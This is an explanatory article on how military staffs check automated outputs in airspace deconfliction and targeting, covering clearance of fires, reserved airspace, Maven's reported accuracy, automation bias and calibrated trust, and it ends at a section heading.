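# Human verification of automated decisions in military airspace deconfliction and targeting

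## What do automated systems decide in airspace control and targeting, and what does it mean to verify them?

In a military staff, human verification means testing an automated output against evidence before anyone acts on it. It matters a great deal in airspace deconfliction and targeting, two tasks that armed forces have partly automated. Airspace deconfliction means keeping aircraft, drones, missiles and shells from being in the same place at the same time. Targeting means finding things to attack, checking and ranking them, and matching each to a weapon. In both tasks, the software usually produces an answer, such as that a stretch of air is clear or that a building is a headquarters, and a person decides what to do about it. The fullest public record of such systems is American, and other armed forces may work differently.

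### A shot through shared air

Suppose an artillery battery wants to fire at an enemy mortar across a valley that friendly helicopters are using. At long range, a howitzer shell climbs several kilometres, so it crosses the heights at which helicopters, drones and sometimes jets fly. Before the gun fires, someone has to confirm that there are no friendly forces or aircraft in the shell's path or the impact area, and that the shot breaks no restriction. Soldiers call this clearance of fires.

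Under the U.S. Army field manual *Airspace Control* (2013), a unit that holds ground does not own the air above it, so the battery's commander cannot declare that air empty. It stays under the joint force commander, and other services, relief flights and civilian airliners may need it too. To keep these users apart, staffs publish airspace coordinating measures, which are volumes of airspace with set times and rules, such as a helicopter corridor or a restricted zone. The manual distinguishes positive control, in which controllers identify, track and direct each aircraft by electronic means, from procedural control, in which everyone follows orders and procedures agreed beforehand. The Army relies mainly on procedural control, so a staff may know a helicopter's planned position better than its actual one.

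If the display shows that a planned shot conflicts with a planned flight, the airspace staff can move the aircraft or ask the artillery staff to change the shell's trajectory or the time of firing. If every change would spoil someone's mission, or the remaining risk exceeds what the commander has agreed to accept, the staff take the matter to the operations officer or the commander, who may have to decide which mission gives way.

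Software does the geometric calculations needed to keep aircraft and weapons fire apart, and gathers most of the data for them. *When Seconds Count* (Ballew, 2026) describes the Realtime Airspace Management Suite, a set of programs that soldiers of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division used in an exercise in California in July 2026. The suite combines airspace measures, fire missions, the reported positions of friendly units, flight corridors and timelines into one picture, then runs a physics-based calculation on it. Some programs also propose a way to avoid a conflict. *Software solution for battlefield airspace planning tested by DARPA, services* (Daigle, 2023) describes a program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that planned flight paths around friendly shells, missiles and aircraft, though only in a simulated battle.

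The Army's main claim for these tools is speed. Ballew, writing on the Army's website, says deconfliction takes a well-trained team more than 45 minutes without the new software and under 5 minutes with it. An officer of the same division had told The Washington Times (2025) that the time had dropped "from minutes to, right now, seconds", and the newspaper reported that the older process took up to 20 minutes. The baselines differ, perhaps because they include different steps. Neither comparison measures how often the faster answer was correct.

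### A building on a list

Suppose a planning staff has a list of several hundred possible targets, including a two-storey building recorded as a militia headquarters. Before anyone attacks it, the staff must confirm that it is still a headquarters, because the militia may have left and a clinic may have moved in.

Staffs divide this work into target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, and target validation, which checks whether the target complies with the law and the rules of engagement and serves the commander's aims. A target can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a correctly identified headquarters may still be off limits, or a building that would be a lawful target as a headquarters may actually be a clinic.

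In this process, software can filter and flag reports, forecast what an enemy unit will do, or recommend a course of action, including which targets to put forward. The best-known American example is Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as cyber) had Maven licences.

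*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical system that combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. Each target is listed with a confidence level, the sources used and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target seems about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in place. The new option involves a bigger blast, so the officers must weigh the target's escape against the added danger to civilians.

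In the artillery case, a second person can check whether two paths cross at a given moment by repeating the calculation with the same numbers. But identifying a building as a headquarters requires an inference from traces such as antennas, visitors and phone calls, and someone who repeats that inference from the same traces may only repeat the original mistake.

### Software that advises and weapons that engage

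All the programs described so far are decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon, by contrast, as any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override.

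Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, explain why the difference between the two kinds of system matters for safety. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is a safeguard only if they can recognise a bad output and are free to reject it.

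Changing a setting can also move a system from one kind to the other. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages targets the system has picked out, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages them by itself. Blanchard and Bruun use Patriot to argue that a system should be classified by how its crew is using it at the time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis could already engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically in the 1980s, once their operators had switched that function on.

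A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a supervising person stops it. In the valley example, software with a human in the loop marks the air as clear and waits for an operator to release the mission to the guns. With a human on the loop, the software releases the mission itself after, say, ten seconds, unless the operator objects. If the operator looks away, the shot is delayed in the first case but goes ahead in the second.

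People, including officials, use phrases such as "human in the loop" loosely. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, researchers and world leaders often cite a US rule requiring a human in the loop, although no such rule exists. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a revision of US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that humans initiate actions. The revision also describes a later stage in which AI would initiate actions and humans would monitor.

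If software proposes a building as a target unprompted and then waits for a person's signature, a human is in the loop if the term only requires human approval, but arguably not if it requires a human to initiate the decision. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which leaves open what the human has looked at.

### Checking is not the same as approving

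Before a strike, staffs do three things that are easily confused. They verify the input data by checking whether the reports that went into the software were true and still are. They verify the output by checking whether the software's answer follows from those reports and fits whatever else the staff can find out. And they authorise the action, which means that someone with the authority to permit it does so and takes responsibility for it.

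In this example, invented like the others, an officer on a night shift opens the entry for the two-storey building. The screen shows "headquarters", a high confidence score, a low estimate of civilian harm and an available aircraft. The officer confirms that this type of target falls within the commander's authority and that the proposed weapon suits it, then signs to authorise the strike. But the newest image behind the entry is fourteen months old, and the officer did not check its date or open it to see whether anything in it pointed to a headquarters. The log will show that a named human approved the target, although nobody has verified anything about the building.

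Inputs and outputs need separate checks because either can be wrong alone. If a helicopter flying at 240 kilometres an hour last reported its position 90 seconds ago, it has since moved 6 kilometres. The software's calculation may be correct for the old position, and an officer who repeats it by hand will get the same useless answer. Only an independent check would help, meaning one that does not share the first system's likely errors, such as a radio call to the pilot. The output can also be wrong when every position is current, for example if the software has the wrong type of shell and draws the arc too low. A radio call would not reveal that error, but a separate calculation of the arc would.

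How much of its input a staff can verify depends on where the input came from. During a US Army trial in December 2025, Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the 4th Infantry Division, told The Washington Times that commanders often don't know the source of their data. He pointed to a scrap of cardboard in his vehicle and said a first sergeant might keep a whole unit's supply status on one like it. Digital links remove some of the copying. A sergeant major quoted in DVIDS's *Two Divisions team on NGC2 transformation* (2026) praised a new artillery system for "taking out the element of human error", because data now passes from machine to machine. Tired people do mistype grid references, and an automatic link prevents those errors, but it also removes the typist's chance to notice that a reference lies in the wrong valley.

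Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems shape a decision before the human gets to it, because they choose what to present and in what order. Even an analyst who thoroughly examines the top ten targets on the screen may learn nothing about a report that the software left out.

### Two ways to trust too much, and one to trust too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the software raised no alarm. Staff make an error of commission if the software labels a clinic a headquarters and they strike it even though a recent photograph in the same file shows ambulances outside. An operator makes an error of omission if he hears a drone team radio that it is launching early,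 but clears a shot because the drone is not yet on the display and the display shows no conflict.

Omission is arguably the harder of the two errors to guard against, because an operator might doubt wrong advice but has nothing to examine when a warning is missing. Requiring staff to review every recommendation would not prevent this error.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is as good as or better than a person's. Suppose an operator once saw the software report a helicopter that wasn't there. The operator now ignores its clearances and telephones every unit before every mission, although the software has since proved more accurate than the calls. During the calls, the mortar across the valley keeps firing at friendly troops. Extra checking isn't always aversion, since the calls would be sensible if the software were unreliable.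 The operator's reliance should match how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand, which researchers call calibrated trust.

### Why the two tasks belong together

Different specialists often clear the shot and confirm the target, but a strike depends on both. If the commander decides to hit the two-storey building with artillery, the staff must be right about what the building is and whether the airspace between it and the gun is clear. A mistake can kill patients in a clinic or a friendly aircrew.

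Both answers also depend on information that was true at some earlier time. The time since then is the data age, and what counts as old differs greatly between the tasks. A helicopter's position is out of date within seconds. A building's use may stay the same for years and then change in an afternoon, without any sign of it on the list.

Once a person approves a decision, there can be very little time to discover a mistake. A shell reaches the height of a low-flying helicopter within seconds of firing, and nobody can recall an ordinary shell. An aircraft already circling over a building can release its bomb almost as soon as the crew receive approval. Planned air strikes take longer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give 72 hours as the lead time of the American cycle for planning daily air missions. That leaves time to check the decision again, but the people inside a target building can also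 change during those three days.

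## Why do military staff re-check what the software tells them?

American officers give mostly practical reasons for checking the new software. The data may be old or incomplete. The software may encounter conditions its designers did not foresee, and the people using it often can't see how it reached a result. Nobody can undo a strike, and the officer who approves one is accountable for it. Officers have said much more in public about these reasons than about how often staff check or what they find.

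### What soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division described

In 2026, the US Army's 4th Infantry Division tested Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's new command software, in a large exercise outside Colorado Springs. Business Insider's *US Army Soldiers Say AI Can't Be Poured on Warfighting Tech* describes a mobile command post where AI sorted intelligence and suggested possible targets. Soldiers could check its output before deciding whether to pursue a strike, and the process still saved hours of work.

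Major Dave Hickox, who manages the division's intelligence collection, said many people treat AI like ranch dressing: they don't know what is in it but assume it improves anything they put it on. He expected flaws in the output and thought it was the soldiers' job to adjust for them. The article does not describe how soldiers double-check the output. They might open the original image, ask another unit, or just reread the proposal, though rereading would verify very little.

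The same division took NGC2 to Fort Irwin in California that summer. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their new tablets. A whiteboard helps a unit keep working when a tablet fails, but it only works as a check if someone fills it in from a separate source, such as radio reports, and compares it with the tablet.

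### Five reasons, and the checks they call for

The first reason is that the data may be unreliable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Major General Michele Edmondson, a senior communications officer, said at an Air Force conference that the service struggles with data integrity, especially in front-line environments. Operating with allies creates more places for errors to enter the data. Dynamic Front, a US-led artillery exercise in Europe in early 2026, connected six national networks, each with its own security rules. Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026) explains that staffs must track a target so that nobody loses or misidentifies it as information passes between headquarters and firing units.

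Software can also leave out something that matters. In an Air Force experiment on matching weapons to targets, an algorithm produced a plan in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes. But Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that some of the algorithm's plans weren't workable. One called for infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. A planner who knows the weather can catch that mistake quickly without knowing anything about the algorithm.

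Unfamiliar conditions are harder to deal with, because the checker may not know which conditions are unfamiliar to the system. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the Pentagon's Maven programme, reports that its image-recognition algorithms performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images. An algorithm trained on pictures of intact tanks on dry ground may do well in tests on similar pictures but badly in a Ukrainian winter.

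All of these faults are harder to find when the software doesn't show how it reached its recommendation. A planner who can see that it did not account for cloud cover knows what to fix, but one who sees only a recommended weapon has to work out what the software might have missed.

Staff also re-check the software's output because a commander cannot undo a fatal strike. Axios warns that delayed data and inaccurate AI outputs could be deadly in combat. Another reason is that someone must take responsibility for the risk. Major General John Cogbill, who commands the Army's 11th Airborne Division, said AI cannot replace "the command responsibility, the risk acceptance" (DVIDS, *LANPAC 2026 Panel Emphasizes the Importance of Decision Superiority*). That responsibility gives a commander reason to check even a very accurate system, though it could also encourage checks done mainly to get a signature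 on record.

### The case for narrow uses

Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued at the same conference as Edmondson that staff should give AI only narrow tasks, at least at first. He said people still have a fairly good idea of what the result of such a task should look like. An experienced planner can then notice an odd answer without following the calculation. Cropsey described a balance between the complexity of the task, a person's ability to connect inputs with outputs, and their trust in the model.

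His argument applies quite well to clearing a shot through shared airspace. An artillery officer knows roughly how high a shell climbs at a given range, so an arc half the expected height should look wrong. But some of the uses the Army finds most attractive are much broader. Business Insider's *US Army leaders say soldiers are drowning in so much battlefield data* (2026) gives an example from Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands a US Army task force in Europe. AI might connect shipping reports, a local power cut and a fertiliser delivery that look unrelated but together suggest that an enemy is fuelling missiles.

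Pickler said the system's benefit was tracking connections across thousands of reports, which analysts would otherwise spend weeks piecing together. An analyst therefore can't check such a warning by intuition or quickly repeat the whole search. They could still check part of it by confirming that the power cut happened or looking for a recent image of the launch site. Those checks would test whether the conclusion is plausible, but not whether the software overlooked an innocent explanation.

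Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser to Army intelligence, also distinguishes between tasks. *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him as saying that automated target recognition has "really earned its place". He also said that automated intelligence analysis does not exist today, because analysis is partly an art. On that view, staff might reasonably accept the software's count of vehicles in a photograph but closely examine its explanation of why they are there.

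### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known figure for Maven's accuracy, about 60 percent, comes from a Bloomberg report of 29 February 2024. Later writers usually cite the report for a comparison from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the report's opening, which is set at a North Carolina base in 2020. A program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

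The 60 percent figure is hard to interpret without the test method. It could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks in a set of images, or that 60 of every 100 objects it labelled as tanks really were tanks. Catching missed tanks requires people to search images in which the software found nothing, while catching false labels requires them to examine what it flagged.

The figure is also old, and developers have changed the system since. The review of Manson's book reports that they cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine in 2021–22. This suggests that they were very selective, but it doesn't show how accurate the remaining algorithms were. Newsmax's *AI at War* reported in April 2026 that the Pentagon and Palantir, Maven's main contractor, had declined to comment on its performance in the war with Iran.

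Damchik's praise in November 2026 did not include an error rate. The same month, Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. *Maven's dawn*, a version of the investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, concerns early use in Somalia. A rise in deaths after the military introduced a tool does not prove that the tool caused it, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed. Still, Shabibi's finding is a reason not to assume that faster targeting is more accurate. There seems to be no newer public figure to replace the 60 percent.

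### What it means to trust a machine the right amount

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), a paper in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it would help. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without enough thought for the people who must work with the result. Abuse may lead to disuse, for example when a commander gives one officer hundreds of alerts an hour and the officer stops reading them.

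In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See asked how people come to rely on a system to the right degree. They defined trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People base this trust on what a system has done (its performance), how it works (its process) and why its designers built it (its purpose). Someone who can't see the process has to judge by performance and purpose, which may be why soldiers put so much weight on whether a tool worked in the last exercise.

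Trust in their account should be calibrated and also specific to a component and a situation. An analyst who trusts Maven "about 60 percent" everywhere would trust it too little on a clear day over open desert, if it does better there, and too much in snow. The amount of checking should therefore change with conditions.

False alarms and misses damage trust in different ways. In an invented example, an airspace tool checks 1,000 planned shots, of which 5 would conflict with an aircraft. It catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 995, or about 50. This means 50 of its 54 warnings are false, but only 1 of its 946 clearances is wrong. Staff see false warnings all the time and may never notice the miss unless an aircrew reports a shell passing close by.

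Joachim Meyer, in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), separated two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when it gives a warning, and reliance, in this narrower sense, means carrying on when it stays silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, so staff start to dismiss warnings. When the system misses hazards, staff mainly lose reliance and watch the airspace themselves even when the display shows no warning.

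Compliance and reliance aren't fully separate. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms reduced both, whereas misses appeared to reduce only reliance. If a designer makes the airspace tool sensitive enough to catch the fifth conflict, the extra false alarms may therefore teach staff to ignore that warning.

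### Agreement with analysts as a test

In *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter* (Wright, 2026), the official transcript of a press call after Dynamic Front, Pickler described one way to decide how much checking a system needs. He said his unit's AI system still had several steps at which people "do a check on work". The goal was for the system's results on 100 target sets to match those of a room of analysts given the same sets 90 to 95 percent of the time. The system was still in development, and he reported no score. He also hoped to have many of the processes fully automated by the following year's exercise.

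Agreement between analysts and a system is useful to measure, but it differs from accuracy. Suppose analysts answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 90 right, and the system agrees with them on 90. The system could be right on all 100, if it disagrees only where the analysts are wrong, or on just 80, if it repeats their 10 mistakes and adds 10 of its own. A unit would need to know the true answers to measure the system's accuracy.

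Exercises are a good place to check both the system and the analysts, since the organisers know where they put the decoys and the real launchers. In war, the system and the analysts may rely on the same old record and agree on the wrong building. The average rate of disagreement also doesn't show which cases they disagree about. Pickler expects to process 1,500 or more targets a day in a large European war, so 5 to 10 percent disagreement would leave at least 75 to 150 cases a day for someone to resolve. Those may be the hard cases, or the ones where a mistake would kill the most people.

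### Trusting the organisation behind the screen

An operator rarely judges only the model. In *Trust in AI* (2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill argue that trust also concerns the system's purpose, its data, how it processes them, its outputs and the wider organisation. NGC2, for example, combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios. A soldier in a moving vehicle cannot inspect them and has to trust that someone else did.

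Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation of the Army's command systems, told Axios that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving unusually and automatically isolated it while investigators examined it. These measures give soldiers good reason to worry less about tampering. But even a secure application can show a clinic as a headquarters if the record behind it is wrong, so someone also has to be responsible for keeping the record current.

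Cropsey said one of his biggest challenges was the underlying infrastructure, where systems had separate owners and incompatible data formats. Merging systems can fix some of that. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Staff may therefore make fewer copying mistakes, but they may also lose a second system to compare with the first. The older systems would have provided an independent check only where they drew on different sources.

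### Do staff really re-check, and is it worth the time?

Almost all the evidence that staff re-check the software's output comes from interviews, press calls and conference remarks. The Army arranged some of these events to show off its equipment, and the officers who spoke were often responsible for making the software work. They may well be describing their practice honestly, and some volunteered its faults. But none of these accounts shows what share of outputs staff checked, how long each check took or how many errors it caught, and there seem to be no published figures of this kind for any American staff.

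It is hard to know whether a check is worthwhile without knowing how many errors it catches and how long it takes. If software proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and each takes three minutes to check, the staff spend 50 hours checking. If the analyst looks at the same image as the software and catches 2 errors, that is 25 hours per error caught. If the analyst uses a different source and catches 15, it is 3 hours and 20 minutes. In both cases, the analyst will also wrongly reject some good targets, which makes the check less worthwhile.

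Claude's experiment shows how easily a check can use up the time that software saves. If a planner rebuilds from scratch a plan that the software produced in 10 seconds, the planner needs 16 minutes again, and the work takes slightly longer than it did before. Checking the plan against the weather, the available aircraft and the commander's restrictions might take a couple of minutes, and would have caught the problem with the infrared weapons. The planner would still need to know which factors the software tends to leave out, and a log of past errors could help with that.

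Repeating a calculation with the same numbers can catch arithmetic or typing mistakes. But where a digital link has already removed most of those mistakes, staff would probably catch more errors by using the time to ask when someone last saw the target.

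## How is a shot cleared through shared airspace, and what do staff re-check?

To clear a shot, staff compare the shell's path with where friendly aircraft are and may go next. Software does this comparison quickly. Staff in an American headquarters mainly need to re-check the information that went into it, such as whether a helicopter corridor is still in use or whether an aircraft is still where the display shows it.

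### From the call for fire to the shot

In the valley example, an observer who can see the enemy mortar sends its location and asks for fire. The request goes to a fire direction centre, where soldiers use software to calculate how to aim the guns. The airspace staff need three results from that calculation: the line from gun to target, the time the shell spends in the air, and the highest point of its path, which gunners call the maximum ordinate.

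A gun can often hit the same target on either a shallow or a steep arc. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 450 metres per second at a target 15 kilometres away would peak at about 1.6 kilometres and land after 36 seconds on the shallow arc, or peak at 8.7 kilometres and land after 84 seconds on the steep one. Air resistance changes these figures, but the steep arc still goes much higher and takes much longer. The battery may need the steep arc to clear a ridge. If it switches to that arc after the staff have cleared the shallow one, they have to start the comparison again.

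The staff compare the shell's path with the airspace coordinating measures in force and with the aircraft they know about. Knowing only the path's highest point isn't enough, because a shell that peaks at 1.6 kilometres passes far above a low helicopter corridor in the middle of the valley but flies straight through the same corridor if it runs just in front of the guns. A staff in a hurry can treat the whole column of air from the ground to the highest point as dangerous. This is simple and safe, but it closes a lot of air that the shell never enters.

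If the comparison shows a conflict, or the staff doubt the display, they radio the aircraft or call its unit to ask where it is and whether it can stay clear. Someone with the authority then approves the shot or holds it. Approval to use the airspace is separate from approval to attack. Under the 2013 U.S. Army manual, the airspace control authority, a commander who runs the airspace system for the whole joint force, can refuse a request for airspace but cannot veto a combat operation. If that commander and the one who wants the airspace can't agree, the joint force commander decides.

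Each step can go wrong in its own way, and a check that catches one error may miss the next.

| Step | What may be wrong | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The observer sent the wrong location | Plot the location and ask the observer to describe the ground there |
| Computed path | The software has the wrong shell, gun position or weather | Calculate the arc separately |
| Comparison | A zone has moved or lapsed, or an aircraft's position is old | Call the headquarters that set up the zone, or the pilot |
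| Query | The wrong aircraft answered, or the pilot misheard | Have the pilot repeat the instruction with the call sign |
| Approval | The approval covers an earlier version of the shot | Read back the target, the arc and the time of firing |

### Tracking aircraft or reserving the air

Staff can keep a shell away from a helicopter by knowing either where the helicopter is or where it has agreed to be. The first method is called positive control. According to *Airspace as a Weapon*, a guide for commanders from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, it requires that controllers be able to locate and identify each aircraft electronically and talk to it continuously. If a ridge blocks the radio or an enemy jams it, controllers may still see the helicopter but can no longer direct it.

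The Army mainly relies on procedural control, which doesn't depend on either condition at the moment of firing. For example, if helicopters have a corridor across the middle of the valley below 300 metres from 02:00 to 02:30, the battery can fire over it during that half hour without knowing where in the corridor they are.

The disadvantage is that reserved airspace is empty most of the time. A helicopter flying at 120 knots covers 10 kilometres of corridor in under three minutes. If the corridor passes in front of the guns, a half-hour reservation stops them firing for 27 minutes longer than the flight needs. Staff can shorten the reservation, but then a helicopter that takes off late may arrive after the reservation has ended.

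Reserved volumes also begin as forecasts. Lower headquarters propose them, and the airspace control authority resolves the conflicts and publishes the result in an airspace control order. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, air planners normally work 72 to 96 hours ahead. By the day of the operation, some missions have moved and others have been added, so staff keep amending the plan. When they re-check a volume, they are often trying to find out whether the version on the screen is the latest.

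### The joint cell in a division headquarters

A US Army division's headquarters can bring this work together in a joint air-ground integration center, which seats the Army's artillery, air-defence and aviation staff with an Air Force team that directs aircraft supporting the division. An artillery officer can then ask the person directing a jet whether it can move.

The arrangement came out of the Iraq war. Neuenswander (2025), in *Updating the TACS/AAGS for Large-Scale Combat Operations*, recounts that in 2007 the American-led command there asked for urgent help because US forces were not equipped to keep very busy airspace safe. The Army and Air Force experimented for four years and published joint procedures for the cell in 2014. A division that shows it can run one may receive a volume of airspace to control, though only by procedural means. Its brigades have smaller airspace staffs,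 who coordinate with the cell but lack the people, training and equipment to control airspace themselves.

Neuenswander, a retired Air Force colonel, also sees a threat to the arrangement in the Army's plan for small, scattered command posts that an enemy cannot destroy in one strike. Under current doctrine, a division whose posts are too small to hold the cell would lose control of its airspace. The Air Force has meanwhile announced cuts of up to 44 percent in the liaison staff it assigns to Army units. If the specialists no longer share a room, they will have to settle conflicts by radio or data link, which an enemy would try to jam.

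Specialists in the cell sit together but have used separate tools. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a transcript of a press call, Major General Ellis said each specialist has "a tool, a box, that talks to another box". Some read radar feeds while others deconflict artillery fire. Ellis wanted to combine these tools into one system so that any trained soldier could do the work from any computer.

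### What the older systems calculate

Two of those older tools are the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) and the Tactical Airspace Integration System (TAIS). AFATDS, the artillery's program, calculates firing data and compares fire missions with the boundaries and restrictions that staff have entered. Troops have used it for years to coordinate mortars, guided missiles and close air support, according to *Kitz eyes commercial software to coordinate US Army firepower* (Demarest, 2024). TAIS, the airspace staff's program, stores the corridors and restricted zones, distributes them to other headquarters, and is supposed to show where aircraft are.

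A shell's path starts in AFATDS, the artillery program, while a helicopter's corridor starts in TAIS, which the airspace staff use. Suppose the airspace staff move a corridor two kilometres north in TAIS, but the change doesn't reach AFATDS. AFATDS then compares the shot with the old corridor and finds no conflict. Both programs have calculated correctly. A phone call would probably expose the mismatch, because each person would read out what was on their own screen.

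Elder, Hoover and Lopez (about 2017), in *Constructing an Airspace Management Team for the Future Force*, advised airspace teams to train monthly with TAIS, AFATDS and related systems and to rehearse the clearance of fires together. Army Colonel Matt Paul called the artillery capability "really robust" but said that it "was not built for how we have to share data in the future", as quoted in *US Army seeks industry input for overhaul of aging artillery software* (Demarest, 2023).

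The Army plans to replace AFATDS with the Artillery Execution Suite, which the sergeant major quoted by DVIDS (2026) praised for removing human error. A voice check is also manual and can introduce a mistake, such as a misheard grid reference, as well as catch one.

### Late changes and a blank display in Iraq

The US Army's Third Infantry Division was unusually frank about these problems in its after-action report on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Helicopters, jets, drones, cruise missiles, rockets, shells and mortar rounds all shared the airspace over the division. Its staff laid out formal airspace measures at least 48 hours ahead and finished resolving conflicts about 24 hours ahead. Each night the air-defence, artillery and aviation representatives met for five to ten minutes with the Air Force liaison officer and the TAIS operator to go through the next day or two.

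Under the division's height rule, jets supporting ground troops stayed above 10,000 feet, and a brigade had to clear the air before firing anything higher. Without air resistance, a shell would spend half its flight falling from its peak, so its peak height would be *gt*²/8, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the total flight time. A shell therefore reaches 10,000 feet, or about 3 kilometres, if it stays up for roughly 50 seconds. Shots with shorter flights could go ahead without a call to the jets, which saved the staff many calls. Helicopters flew lower, so during close attacks a brigade's own fire support officer controlled them and knew when they were in the area.

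TAIS distributed the airspace measures adequately, but its aircraft tracking never worked during the campaign. The operators lacked encryption equipment and the right cable, two people struggled to put up the antenna in time, and sand got into the electronics. The division's leaders instead tracked aircraft on an air-defence workstation, using the division's own radars and a separate data link. This gave them a usable picture, though the division warned against letting the extra job interfere with the radars' search for enemy aircraft.

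Reserved airspace also caused trouble, mainly because other headquarters kept changing it. The corps artillery, one level above the division, moved the hazard zones around its firing positions at the last minute. The 4th Brigade, which flew the division's helicopters, might learn three hours before an operation that a new zone lay directly under its route. The zones also changed size, from 16 by 16 to 7 by 7 and then 3 by 3, presumably in kilometres. Staff sent out the changes quickly through AFATDS, TAIS and a third system, but nobody had time to work out how the changes would affect the plan.

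Even when a zone was drawn correctly, pilots couldn't tell whether anyone was still firing from it. The 4th Brigade had to ask the division's artillery, the corps artillery and the corps airspace staff to learn the "ground truth". The division recommended that the artillery publish or radio each zone's status, so that aircraft could fly over zones where firing had stopped, as well as stay out of active ones.

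The division judged its airspace work successful overall. It recorded one conflict with aircraft from outside the division that might have ended with friendly forces killing each other, but staff resolved it at the last moment. The division kept this record itself, and any close call that nobody noticed would be missing from it. The account still shows why staff did not simply trust the screen, since the tracking function was blank and the zones could be out of date.

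The division also reported that its brigades owned the airspace above their boundaries. This conflicts with later doctrine, and Elder and his co-authors later listed it as a myth. A brigade that believes it may not ask about aircraft that another headquarters has sent through that airspace.

### How far away is far enough?

An aircraft's last known position is useful only if the staff allow for how far it could have flown since. If they don't know its course, they have to assume that it may be heading straight for the shell's path. It is then safely clear only if

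distance from the shell's path > speed × (data age + approval delay + flight time of the shell).

Suppose a helicopter flies at 62 metres per second and its reported position is 40 seconds old. The staff take 30 seconds to approve the shot, and the shell is in the air for 60 seconds. In those 130 seconds the helicopter could travel about 8 kilometres, so staff should re-check anything reported closer than that. If approval takes five minutes instead, the total is 400 seconds and the distance about 25 kilometres.

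The area in which the helicopter might be grows even faster, from about 200 square kilometres to about 1,900. In a busy sky, the larger circle will contain more aircraft, and staff may have to call each one. The circle keeps growing while they make those calls, so a slow check can make the information it is meant to confirm out of date.

Suppose the staff need to ask ten pilots for their positions, at 20 seconds a call. By the time the tenth pilot has answered, the first answer is three minutes old and that aircraft may be 11 kilometres from where the pilot reported it. It would be better to ask each pilot to stay south of the river until the staff call again, because that agreement holds for as long as the pilot keeps to it.

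An airspace coordinating measure is the same sort of agreement, made in advance and published to everyone. Staff use reserved airspace when tracking is poor because they then don't need to know where the helicopter is, provided that the crew have received the current order and are following it. The Third Infantry Division's difficulties show how that condition can fail. Because the reserved zones can be out of date, staff have to re-check them instead of the helicopter's position.

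If staff settle the restrictions and the approval first, then update the helicopter's position just before firing, most of the approval delay no longer counts in the calculation. In the example, that leaves 100 seconds, or about 6 kilometres of flight, however long the approval took. The formula is conservative about the helicopter's course but leaves out errors in reported positions, the scatter of shells and the spread of fragments, so a real safety margin would have to be larger.

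### The Army's claim of under five minutes

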